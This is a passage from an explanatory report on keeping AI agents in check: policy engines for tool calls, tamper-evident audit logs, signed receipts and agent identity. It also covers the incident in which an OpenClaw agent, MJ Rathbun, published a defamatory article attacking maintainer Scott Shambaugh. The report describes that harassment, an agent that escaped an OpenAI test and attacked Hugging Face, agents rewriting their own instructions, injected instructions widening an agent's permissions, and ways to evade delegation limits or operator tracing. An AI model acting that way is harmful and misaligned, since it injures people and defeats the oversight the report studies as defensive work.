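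The daily cap is more awkward to enforce because engines such as Cedar evaluate each request separately and keep no record of earlier ones. The shop's own software would have to track the total and supply it with each request. Tallam considers this a poor way to handle an agent's history. It seems manageable for a single running total, but would become harder if the rules depended on everything the agent had read that day.

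*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language designed specifically for agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or have the model reconsider its plan. The last is weaker than the others because it returns the decision to the model.

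Progent's rules also govern tool calls, but they can change with each task. A language model writes a policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent gathers more information. A business can add fixed rules that apply to every task, which the model-written policy cannot override. The shop's three limits would be fixed rules of this kind.

Joshi and colleagues argue that rules need to express duties as well as permissions and prohibitions, because permission in a business often comes with a duty. AgenticRei's rules are *deontic*, meaning they state what someone may, must not or must do. For instance, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the head of security. A dispensation can waive a duty in stated circumstances, and priorities determine which rule applies when two conflict. Rules can also refer to categories, so if a hospital bans agents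 from reading protected health information, the ban covers a new type of record as soon as someone classifies it as health information.

Schneider's limit applies to these duties. AgenticRei can register the duty to notify, set a deadline and alert someone if the deadline passes, but it relies on the agent to send the notification. Joshi and colleagues accept this and compare it with how organisations and courts usually handle obligations, which is to follow up afterwards.

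The policy algebra of Tripathi and colleagues combines rules from different sources. Suppose the shop's agent has tools for refunds and emails and £60 left to spend today. It passes a case to a delivery agent that has tools for refunds and courier bookings, a budget of £100 and a rule that a person must approve every refund. Under the algebra, the delivery agent can use only the refund tool for this case, because both agents have it, and can spend only £60, the smaller budget. A person must still approve every refund. Without a method like this, an agent could escape its own limits by asking a less restricted agent to act for it.

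### What the proofs cover

Some of these systems come with mathematical proofs, which are easy to misread as proofs that an agent is safe.

Progent's proof concerns changes to a policy during a task. In the email example, the first policy allows only a search for Alice's email. Once the agent has read the to-do list, it needs to read other emails and post to Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy. Later it proposes a narrower one that lets the agent post only to the user's own account. The planted instruction might lead the model to propose a policy that also allows sending email.

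Progent compares each new policy P′ with the old one P using a solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic. If P already allowed every call that P′ allows, written A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. The set of allowed calls can therefore never grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. How much this protects depends on how well the approver can tell the honest request for Slack access from the malicious request for email access, since both arise from something the agent read.

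Tripathi and colleagues prove that combining two policies never loosens either one, and that the combined policy is no stricter than the two together require. Both results follow fairly directly from the definitions, since the overlap of two sets of tools cannot contain a tool that one of them lacks. The results hold only for the policies and facts as the system represents them, so if the shop's database wrongly marks an order as late, the system will approve the refund.

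AgentSpec precisely defines what each rule does, but has no theorem about the result. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) notes that Cedar is formally verified, with a verification effort in the proof language Lean alongside the working code. Such a proof can show that the software evaluates rules as the language defines them, but not that £50 was the right limit.

### What the tests found

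| System | Test | Violations | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Risky code, household robot tasks, driving scenarios | Flagged 333 of 422 attempts to run code after risky requests; stopped all robot hazards and traffic violations | A few milliseconds per check; success on safe robot tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| Progent | Planted instructions in two sets of everyday tasks | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% in one set and from 70.3% to 3.9% in the other | Little change in task completion |
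| Policy algebra | 1,936 actions in business workflows, 842 of them unsafe | Stopped or restricted 798 unsafe actions, against 565 for a simpler checker | Median delay of 71 milliseconds, against 38; task completion of 86.9%, against 90.7% |
| AgenticRei | Worked examples | No attack test | Under 10 milliseconds per decision |

These figures do not rank the systems, because the tests measured different things. Some of them also need unpacking.

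Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented unsafe code in over 90% of cases. They gave a coding agent 30 risky requests in each of 25 categories, and the agent tried to run code 422 times. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw that the request described. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. They had written the rules from the same risk descriptions that the test used, so the result shows that AgentSpec can express rules against known dangers, but it is weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has described.

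Progent's main results come from tests in which the system automatically approved every request for wider permissions, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore had no effect in those tests, and attacks succeeded less often because of the policies that the language model wrote. The first policy, written before the agent had read anything an attacker could alter, already reduced successful attacks in the first set of tasks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were requests for wider permissions, so a careful user would not face constant requests. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than current ones, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to agents in use today.

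The policy algebra let through 44 unsafe actions. Tripathi and colleagues trace these failures to wrong or missing facts, such as a mislabeled document or a tool without a risk tag, rather than to the checker's logic. The algebra did worst on attempts to break out of a restricted environment or reach a network, catching 34 of 43. It caught all 104 attempts to escape a restriction by passing work to a less restricted agent, which is the problem it was designed for. The researchers built the test themselves and compared the algebra with a simpler checker that looked only at a user's role and a list of approved tools.

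### What checking costs

These checks add little delay unless the software has to ask a person. AgentSpec took under 3 milliseconds to evaluate a rule, while the coding agent needed about 25 seconds for a task. The slowest 5% of the policy algebra's checks took 184 milliseconds or more, which would hardly matter to a customer waiting for a refund.

Stopping safe actions is a more serious drawback. The policy algebra interfered with 46 of 1,094 safe actions (4.2%), twice as many as the simpler checker. At that rate, a shop whose agent proposed 1,000 proper refunds would hold up about 42 of them. Some would only wait for approval, but others would fail. Customers would suffer these delays and failures, although the safeguard mainly protects the shop. Task completion fell by about four percentage points both in this test and in AgentSpec's robot tests. That drop seems acceptable where an error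 could empty a bank account, but perhaps not for an agent that books meeting rooms.

### Who writes the rules

Someone also has to write the policy and keep it up to date. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's firm guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. A small company like PocketOS would struggle to write rules for every tool.

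Language models can do some of the work of writing the rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's written instructions, its tool definitions and the company's policy documents into Cedar rules. One part of the system generates the rules and another criticises them until they meet a set standard. The finished rules are applied without a model, so a mistake in them at least stays in one place where a person can find it.

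Wang and colleagues tested rules written by OpenAI's o1 model and found that some were too narrow and others too broad. Given examples of important system files that an agent should not delete, the model wrote rules that protected those files but not similar ones. Asked to prevent harm from spilt liquids, it banned a robot from pouring altogether, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant. In the driving tests, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. Current models would probably do better, but someone who knows what the rules are for would still need to review them.

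Rules also change once in use. Joshi and colleagues describe how staff in financial services relax an agent's limits a little at a time, until a cautious trial has become a high-risk system that nobody decided to create. The shop might raise its £50 limit to £75 in a busy week and to £100 the following month. AgenticRei keeps such a limit in the policy and records which version of the policy applied to each decision, so an investigator could find out when the limit changed. Joshi and colleagues say that finding a secure way to let junior managers adjust some rules without overriding those set above them is still an open problem.

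## Records that let an outsider check what an agent did

Suppose a customer complains that the online shop's agent refused a refund the shop owed. The shop checks its log and replies that the agent followed the rules. The customer cannot tell whether the log is complete or was changed after the complaint. Software that checks the agent's actions beforehand may have decided correctly, but an outsider can confirm this only from evidence that the shop could not have changed without detection.

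### What an audit has to establish

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that no agent system can be accountable if nobody can audit it. Their example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. An auditor needs to find out what happened, whether it broke the company's policy and who was responsible. A reliable answer depends on five conditions, which the researchers call dimensions of auditability:

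- *Action recoverability*: the record covers every action that matters, in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry for a database query is of little use without the query itself and the data that came back.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: the record includes blocked attempts, retries and approvals. If the agent tried to send a different email, hit a block and reworded it, a record of only the final email would make a workaround look routine.
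- *Policy checkability*: the record contains the facts needed to decide whether an action complied with a policy.
- *Responsibility attribution*: the record connects an action to the people and systems that led to it.
- *Evidence integrity*: nobody can change the record without detection.

A policy check can have three results: the agent complied, it broke the policy, or the record has too little information to tell. If a shop requires a manager's approval for large refunds but its log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether any large refund complied, even if the log has millions of entries. The log must therefore contain the information needed to check each rule, a condition that Nian and colleagues limit to rules that a program can check.

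### What a useful record contains

For one of the shop's refunds, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Task assigned by the customer service manager, valid until 31 March | Whether anyone gave the agent this job |
| Policy | Refund policy, version 3 | Whether the checker used the rules then in force |
| Action | Refund £45 on order 2071 | What the agent tried to do |
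| Inputs | Courier's delivery date; total refunded so far that day | Whether the facts justified the decision |
| Decision | Allow, no approval needed | Whether the rules and facts lead to this result |
| Effect | Payment company's reference number | Whether the money moved |

The decision and the effect need separate fields because the checker might allow a refund that then fails at the payment company. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) also distinguishes evidence that someone authorised an action from evidence that the action took place.

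AgentBound, the checker that combines an agent's permissions with its owner's and the site's rules, issues a receipt for each decision. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. The receipt identifies the agent's delegation and version 3 of its owner's rules. It shows that the permissions allowed the launch but the owner's rules called for a review, so the launch needed a person's approval. The agent signs the receipt, and AgentBound then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature, so any later change to either is detectable. An outsider with the receipt, the public keys and the archived rules can rerun the decision and compare the results. Kaul and colleagues designed a benchmark for the system but reported no results from it.

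*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a prototype from the company AlphaBitCore that is meant to let outsiders replay the whole task as well as the decision. The system starts with a "contract" that sets out who the agent acts for, what it may do, under which policy and for how long. Every later event refers back to that contract. The system rejects a record in which a refused action is followed by a change that the refusal should have prevented. To replay a task, an auditor also needs copies of what the agent read. For instance, if the agent looked up a share price, the auditor needs the price data the agent received, because the website may have changed since.

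### Why the full chain of delegation is harder to record

Suppose agent A passes a task to agent B. Agent B picks an add-on made by another company, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. Software that intercepts the call can record that agent B made it, which tool was used, and what values were sent. But the call may not show why agent B picked that add-on, which agent gave it the task, or which person instructed that agent. Each earlier step would have had to pass that information along, and those steps may have run in different software with a different log format.

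Nian and colleagues found this limit in their own tool, which records which agent made a call and in which session, but only part of the chain behind the call. They list capturing the whole chain, without making every developer adopt one format, as an open problem. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that when work passes between companies, the records on both sides have to match and refer to each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that each company sign the record of what its own agents did. The company could not later disown a signed record, though the signature would not prove that the record is true.

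The system or account that directly carried out a harmful action may be the least useful thing for the injured person to identify. An email provider, for example, can identify the account that sent a harmful message without knowing who set the agent to work.

### Testing whether such records are practical

Nian and colleagues group tools by when they work. Detection tools scan an agent's code before deployment. They can find missing logs but can't show what the agent will do. Enforcement tools check live actions against rules and can record them at the same time. Recovery tools work afterwards, extracting information from whatever evidence survives. The researchers tested one tool of each kind.

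For detection, the researchers scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. About 64% involved tools that accept a model's output without checking it. The researchers infer that projects without basic security are unlikely to keep trustworthy logs. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure the logs.

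The enforcement tool Aegis checks each tool call and writes a signed record of it. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The delay is the most useful of the three results because it suggests that a company can't easily excuse missing records by saying that keeping them would slow its agent down.

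The recovery tool hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a shared text. In groups of four to six agents, it correctly attributed between 82% and 87% of the text. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, its agent-level score fell to between 21% and 25%. Other methods scored 4% at most, but the tool's score is still too low to hold anyone responsible. Because the method identifies who wrote a passage, it may not help when the harm came from a payment or a deletion.

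The researchers built all three tools themselves and did not fully audit any deployed system. They examined only open-source projects, so commercial agents may keep better or worse records.

### A hash chain over three refunds

Evidence integrity often relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short value called a hash. In a hash chain, each new hash depends on the previous hash and the new event:

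h(i) = H(h(i−1), event i)

In a toy version simple enough to work by hand, H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new refund amount and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts at 0, and the agent refunds £45, £48 and £49.

- h(1) = remainder of (31 × 0 + 45) ÷ 97 = 45
- h(2) = remainder of (31 × 45 + 48) ÷ 97 = 85
- h(3) = remainder of (31 × 85 + 49) ÷ 97 = 65

The shop gives the last hash, 65, to an auditor. Later, somebody at the shop changes the second refund to £18 or deletes it.

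| | Original log | Second refund changed to £18 | Second refund deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash after £45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Hash after second refund | 85 | 55 | – |
| Hash after £49 | 65 | 8 | 86 |

The auditor recalculates the chain from the log, gets 8 or 86 instead of 65, and knows that the log has changed. With only 97 possible hashes, the shop could easily find a false log that also ends in 65. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two logs with the same hash.

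The auditor's copy of the last hash is essential. If only the shop holds that hash, it can change the refund, recalculate the chain, sign it again and present 8 as the correct value. Even with an auditor, the shop can rewrite any entries added since it last sent a hash, so it needs to send hashes often.

If the agent also paid a fourth refund of £47 that nobody logged, the log would still have three entries and end in 65, so it would pass the check. It would also pass if the second refund had been £84 but the software had logged it as £48 from the start. A hash chain protects whatever was logged, even if it was false or incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a test by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

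### Checking a log against someone else's

The missing £47 refund would appear on the payment company's statement. Zhao shows what such a comparison can settle with an invented case, in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy covers emails with attachments and requires a separate server to issue an approval naming the recipient and the file.

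One email has no such approval, although somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. The server's log for the hour when another email was sent has been lost, so an auditor cannot say whether anyone approved that email. In another case, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail system delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

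A single well-documented violation can refute a claim about every email, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no email is missing from the record. More generally, Zhao proves that if a violation could have happened without changing any record outside the company's control, no signature or hash chain on the company's own log can establish that the company complied. In practice, consequential actions should go through a component that the agent does not control and that keeps a second record.

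The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao points out, the requirement does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

### What signed receipts add

A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. It shows who signed a record and whether the record has changed since. An outsider still has to trust that the signer recorded the truth, and in both AgentBound and Proof of Execution, the signer may well be the company that runs the agent.

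Rhodes and Kang set out this dependence in a proof. In simplified form:

Pr(a misleading record passes) ≤ Pr(forgery) + Pr(an action went unrecorded) + Pr(an input went undeclared) + Pr(the clock was wrong)

Good cryptography makes forgery extremely unlikely as long as the keys stay secret, but it does nothing about the other three. To reduce the chance of an unrecorded action, Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials to make changes and have it log each change before making it. This would fail if an agent found another working key, as the PocketOS agent did.

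The prototype adds about 2.7 milliseconds to a task. A typical record of eight events takes up 1.1 kilobytes when compressed, so a company running 10,000 tasks a day would need about 330 megabytes to store a month's records. Copies of everything the agents read could take ten to a hundred times as much. The prototype rejected every altered record and every attempt to bypass the checker in 10,000 trials of each attack, but it ran on one machine and the attackers did not have stolen keys. Rhodes and Kang stress that a valid record does not show that the contract was well chosen.

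In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) has the service that receives the agent's request do the signing. In Figuera's system, Sello, the shop's payment company would sign a receipt for each refund, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could then forge a receipt. Each receipt is under half a kilobyte and takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds to make, not counting the time needed to send it to a public log.

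An agent that avoids participating services leaves no Sello receipts, and a dishonest service could sign false ones. Whoever runs the public log could also leave out some receipts when responding to a request. According to Figuera, no services had adopted the system as of mid-2026, and they have little reason to do so unless someone requires it. Sello is also less useful to third parties than to the agent's owner. For example, the customer with the refund complaint could not read the encrypted receipt without the shop's help.

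### What secure hardware adds

A receipt from the shop's checker is less convincing if the shop could have modified the checker. Secure hardware can run a program in a protected part of a computer, called a trusted execution environment, and produce an attestation, which is signed evidence that a particular piece of software ran there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that an outsider can use an attestation to check that a program is the expected version without inspecting the machine. The shop could publish its checker's code and let customers or auditors confirm that the shop is running that code.

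The outsider must trust the hardware's maker and understand what the software does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that if the code is secret, an attestation can prove that a particular program ran but not that it was a good one. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that the secure environment's protection doesn't cover outside tools and services, so the shop's attested checker could still receive a wrong delivery date from the courier. Software that works as intended can also carry out a bad instruction.

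Attestation needs suitable hardware but takes far less computation than proving the same thing mathematically. *VET Your Agent* (2025) reports that modern secure hardware can run even leading language models. But many agents send their requests to a model on another company's servers, which the deployer's attestation does not cover. The paper concludes that no single method is enough for these agents, whether secure hardware, mathematical proofs or repeating the work on several computers.

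### What zero-knowledge proofs add

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The shop could use one to prove that every refund in its records met its rules, while keeping its customers' names and its fraud thresholds private.

The proof does not show that the private figures behind it are true. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026), the proof relies on values that a party committed to beforehand, whereas Proof of Execution relies on a trusted recorder. If the shop commits to a false delivery date, the proof will still pass. Proofs about a model's output have the same problem. According to *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), a model can correctly compute a confident falsehood, and a proof of that computation would be valid. A proof about an agent's code also does not show that the agent a customer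 is dealing with runs that code.

Proofs about large models also take a lot of computation. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* cites one system that needs minutes to prove a single answer and another that is thousands of times slower than running the model. Proofs about small programs, such as one that enforces a refund limit, are more practical.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a faster kind of proof that an agent's output matches a repeat run. The proof takes less than a second to produce instead of minutes, and it hides the prompts and outputs from the auditor. By design, only an auditor named in advance can rely on it, so nobody can pass it on as evidence. It may suit a regulator's routine inspection, but it would be of little use to a customer who has to persuade a court.

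### What developers disclose

Most of these techniques are still prototypes, and developers publish much less about the agents already in use. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They looked for 45 items of information on each agent and gave its developer four weeks to correct the results.

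| Information found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Reference to a safety framework | 15 |
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |
| Signed web requests that a site can verify | 1 |

Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for information on eight safety items per agent and found none for 135 of the 240 entries. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information on one each. The gaps matter most for agents that work with little supervision. The AI Agent Index website reports that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents came with any safety evaluation of their behaviour as agents.

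Missing information does not prove that an agent went untested. The researchers relied on public documents and developers' replies, and did not test the products themselves. Only four developers sent substantive comments. Still, a customer cannot tell an agent that nobody tested from one whose results are secret. The website still carried the 2025 edition in June 2026, so the counts do not cover agents released this year.

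Action traces are the closest thing to an audit record, but they mainly help the person using the agent. An outsider affected by the agent's actions would not normally see them. Signed requests can help outsiders a little more. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends to a website, so the site can confirm which product sent it, though the signature alone does not identify the user.

### The case against logging everything

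A full record of the shop's refunds would contain customers' messages, addresses and purchases. Data protection law in the EU and elsewhere restricts how much personal information a company may collect and keep. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed audit records can conflict with these rules, and suggest redaction, encryption and recording only what a policy needs. They do not show which of these methods would leave enough evidence for an audit.

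The shop could store hashes in place of the data, as Sello's receipts do for the inputs and outputs of each request. But a plain hash does little to protect anything easy to guess, because anyone could hash every amount from £1 to £50 and see which one matches. The shop could instead keep customers' details separately, put only a randomised hash of them in the chain, and delete the details when the law requires it. The chain would still pass its check after the deletion, but nobody could confirm that the facts had justified a refusal. A sensible minimum would be to keep the details for as long as a customer can bring a complaint.

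Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. Publishing the shop's fraud rules would help people get around them. The shop could instead show the rules to an auditor in confidence, or use the more demanding proofs described above. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes another option, in which a language model inside secure hardware inspects a company's secret code and releases only a score. Outsiders would then have to trust the model's judgement of the code, which seems a weak basis for settling a dispute.

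Reviewing the records probably costs more than storing them. A company with 10,000 tasks a day and eight events per task would produce 80,000 entries daily, far more than its staff could read. Programs can check entries against precise rules and compare them with a second party's records, leaving people to examine mismatches and complaints. Zhao recommends limiting the second party's record to the fields needed to test the claim, and restricting who can see it and for how long. This seems a better default than logging everything, provided the records always cover payments, deletions and messages to strangers.

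## An agent whose operator was unknown

An audit record is of little use to a person harmed by an AI agent if they do not know whom to ask for it. In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking the software developer Scott Shambaugh by name. He could see which account had posted it and knew that an agent was using the account, but he did not know who the agent's operator, the person who had deployed it, was.

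### The rejected code

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers review code that strangers submit through GitHub, a site for developing and sharing software. The fullest account of the incident is Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four blog posts.

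The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model memory and tools. People install OpenClaw on their own or rented computers. On 10 February, the agent submitted a small change to make matplotlib faster. The maintainers had labelled the task "Good first issue" because they wanted beginners to learn on it (Willison, 2026). They also required a person to understand and vouch for any new code. Shambaugh closed the request.

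The agent then wrote a 1,100-word article titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", posted it on its own website, and linked to it from the closed request. In the first post of his series, which Longterm Wiki has archived, Shambaugh says the agent searched for personal information, presented invented details as fact, and blamed the rejection on insecurity and prejudice.

About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its article. Shambaugh quickly published a reply and later judged that it had worked. A Hacker News comment, evidently by Shambaugh, says that the episode "completely upended my life" but will probably do no lasting damage.

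### The operator's instructions

Six days after the article appeared, the operator came forward anonymously. According to the statement that Shambaugh quotes, the agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to blog often about its work, and described the project as a kind of social experiment. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before the agent posted it.

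The agent's standing instructions were in SOUL.md, a file that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of every session (Bau Lab, *OpenClaw AI Agents*). The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down if it was right. Its "only real rule" banned obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information, then added, "Everything else is fair game." The file also invited the agent to rewrite it. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared, so the agent may have added it.

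Nobody has verified the operator's version of events, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The main evidence for the first possibility is Shambaugh's finding that the GitHub account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the article appearing eight hours in. A person is very unlikely to have typed everything during that time. The activity is weaker evidence that nobody prompted the attack, because the operator could have sent the agent a message at any time.

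On either account, the only limits on what the agent could say about people were instructions. No software held its articles for approval, and a program could not easily have checked whether the agent was following the instruction "don't be obnoxious."

### Who could have stopped it

After the article was out, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days. The operator could have shut it down then, or required approval for each article. The operator had taken more care over their own safety, running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts so that it could not leak their personal data. Hacker News commenters quote the operator as saying that, at worst, maintainers would have to close a request and block the account. But blocking the account from matplotlib would not have taken down an article on the agent's own website.

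GitHub could have removed the article, since it hosted the website as well as the account. The companies supplying the language models could have refused particular requests, but the operator switched between several of them, so none saw everything the agent did. OpenClaw's developers probably had no way to stop a copy running on someone else's machine. But they chose its default settings, including a SOUL.md file whose instructions to the agent include "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." *No One to Blame* (2026) traces the agent's human persona to those defaults rather than to a deliberate disguise by the operator.

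Shambaugh had few remedies. The operator apologized "if" the experiment had caused personal harm, and the agent stopped work after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Both depended on the operator choosing to come forward. A defamation claim would have needed a defendant, and commenters on Hacker News disagreed about whether the article contained false statements of fact. The AI Incident Database still lists the deployer as unknown.

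The operator was also deleting the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a tool that reconstructs an OpenClaw agent's activity from the logs, conversations and settings on the machine where it ran. Such files from this agent's machine could have shown whether the operator ordered the attack and whether the agent had edited its own instructions.

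The same week, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story in an article with quotations that an AI system had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh considered this an example of accountability working, because readers knew which organisation to complain to and it had a reputation to protect.

### Why private agents are hard to trace

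When a company's customer service agent makes a mistake, the customer knows which company is behind it. A privately run agent may involve a model supplier, the agent software's developers, a hosting company and an operator, none of whom the injured person can identify. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models, as MJ Rathbun was.

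In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe how the evidence needed to identify an agent's operator is split between the victim and the model supplier. The victim sees the harmful act but not the model calls behind it. The supplier has logs that link each call to a customer's account, but cannot tell which of its many sessions caused the harm. In 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an attack by an agent that had escaped from an OpenAI test. OpenAI had separately noticed something wrong with the test. The attack traffic did not identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations.

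Chocron and colleagues propose a way to join the two halves of the evidence:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. An unusual reference number in a support message would do.
2. The agent passes the phrase to its model along with the rest of the message.
3. The body asks the model supplier to search its logs for that phrase within a short period.
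4. The supplier finds the session and the account behind it. It can then warn the operator, suspend the account or answer a court order.

The method worked almost every time in tests with operators who were not trying to hide. An operator who expects it could try to remove the signal by having software paraphrase everything before the model sees it. For such cases, the signal is a combination of topic, tone or layout that the agent needs for its task, so removing it also makes the agent worse at its job.

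GitHub could probably have traced MJ Rathbun this way, since the agent read and answered comments on its code. GitHub would have had to ask several suppliers, and to act while the agent was still running. Shambaugh could not have done it alone, because suppliers would accept requests only from authorised bodies. The method also fails if the operator runs the model on their own hardware, because no supplier then keeps a log.

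### Identifiers, delegation and signed requests

Other proposals would have agents carry identification before anything goes wrong. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest giving an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also lets people look up information about other 747s. They think identifiers are most warranted for systems that could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier would let a platform act against only the agent causing harm.

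An identifier distinguishes one agent from another but may not show who authorised it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes authenticated delegation, in which credentials link an agent to the person it acts for and state the scope of its authority. The service where the agent is registered can confirm that the agent exists and match an identifier that works across the internet to the one the service uses internally.

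Websites also need to verify that a request comes from the agent it claims to come from. A program ordinarily sends its own name, which can be false or left out. In its dispute with Perplexity, Amazon complained of an agent that did not identify itself. Under the Web Bot Auth protocol, the operator of an automated service digitally signs each request. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* compares the signature to a police badge that anyone can check against a database, as opposed to someone in a costume shouting that they are a police officer.

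### One check by a website

Suppose a code-hosting site accepts an agent's comments only if the agent provides all three kinds of identification. When an agent from a company called Acme tries to post a comment, the site fetches Acme's public key from Acme's website and uses it to check the signature on the request. It also checks that the signature is recent, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

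Next the site reads the delegation credential, in which an identity service states that user 4821 has authorised agent 77 to comment on code until 6 pm. The site checks the identity service's signature, the agent's number, the permitted action and the expiry time. All four checks pass, so the site publishes the comment and keeps a copy of the credentials.

| Credential | What the site has verified | What it still does not know |
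|---|---|---|
| Signed request | The request came from whoever holds Acme's key | Whether someone stole the key |
| Agent identifier | The comment came from the instance registered as agent 77 | What instructions or model the agent used |
| Delegation credential | The identity service says user 4821 authorised comments | Who user 4821 is, and whether they expected this comment |

Such a check does not show whether the comment is true or fair. MJ Rathbun could have passed one, since its operator had told it to blog. Identification would therefore not have prevented the article, but it would have given Shambaugh somewhere to send a complaint on the first day.

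A signature would have helped less if the operator had made their own key with no identity service behind it, because it would have shown only that the same key-holder was back. Maintainers could still have used it to tell an agent with a record of good fixes from a newcomer using its name.

### NIST's work and adoption so far

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that information should be fixed or change with each task, and how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project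 to demonstrate working systems.

NIST has published a summary of the comments but is still collecting feedback, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Its staff have also blogged on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) followed with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which gives principles for building one.

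This work might not have helped Shambaugh much. The NIST concept paper is about agents that can access enterprise systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. A company can require credentials for agents inside its own network, but MJ Rathbun was a stranger's agent on a public site. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains more broadly that NIST's AI safety playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed".

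Adoption seems to be at an early stage. Only one of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index signed its web requests. In August 2026 the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Anonymity

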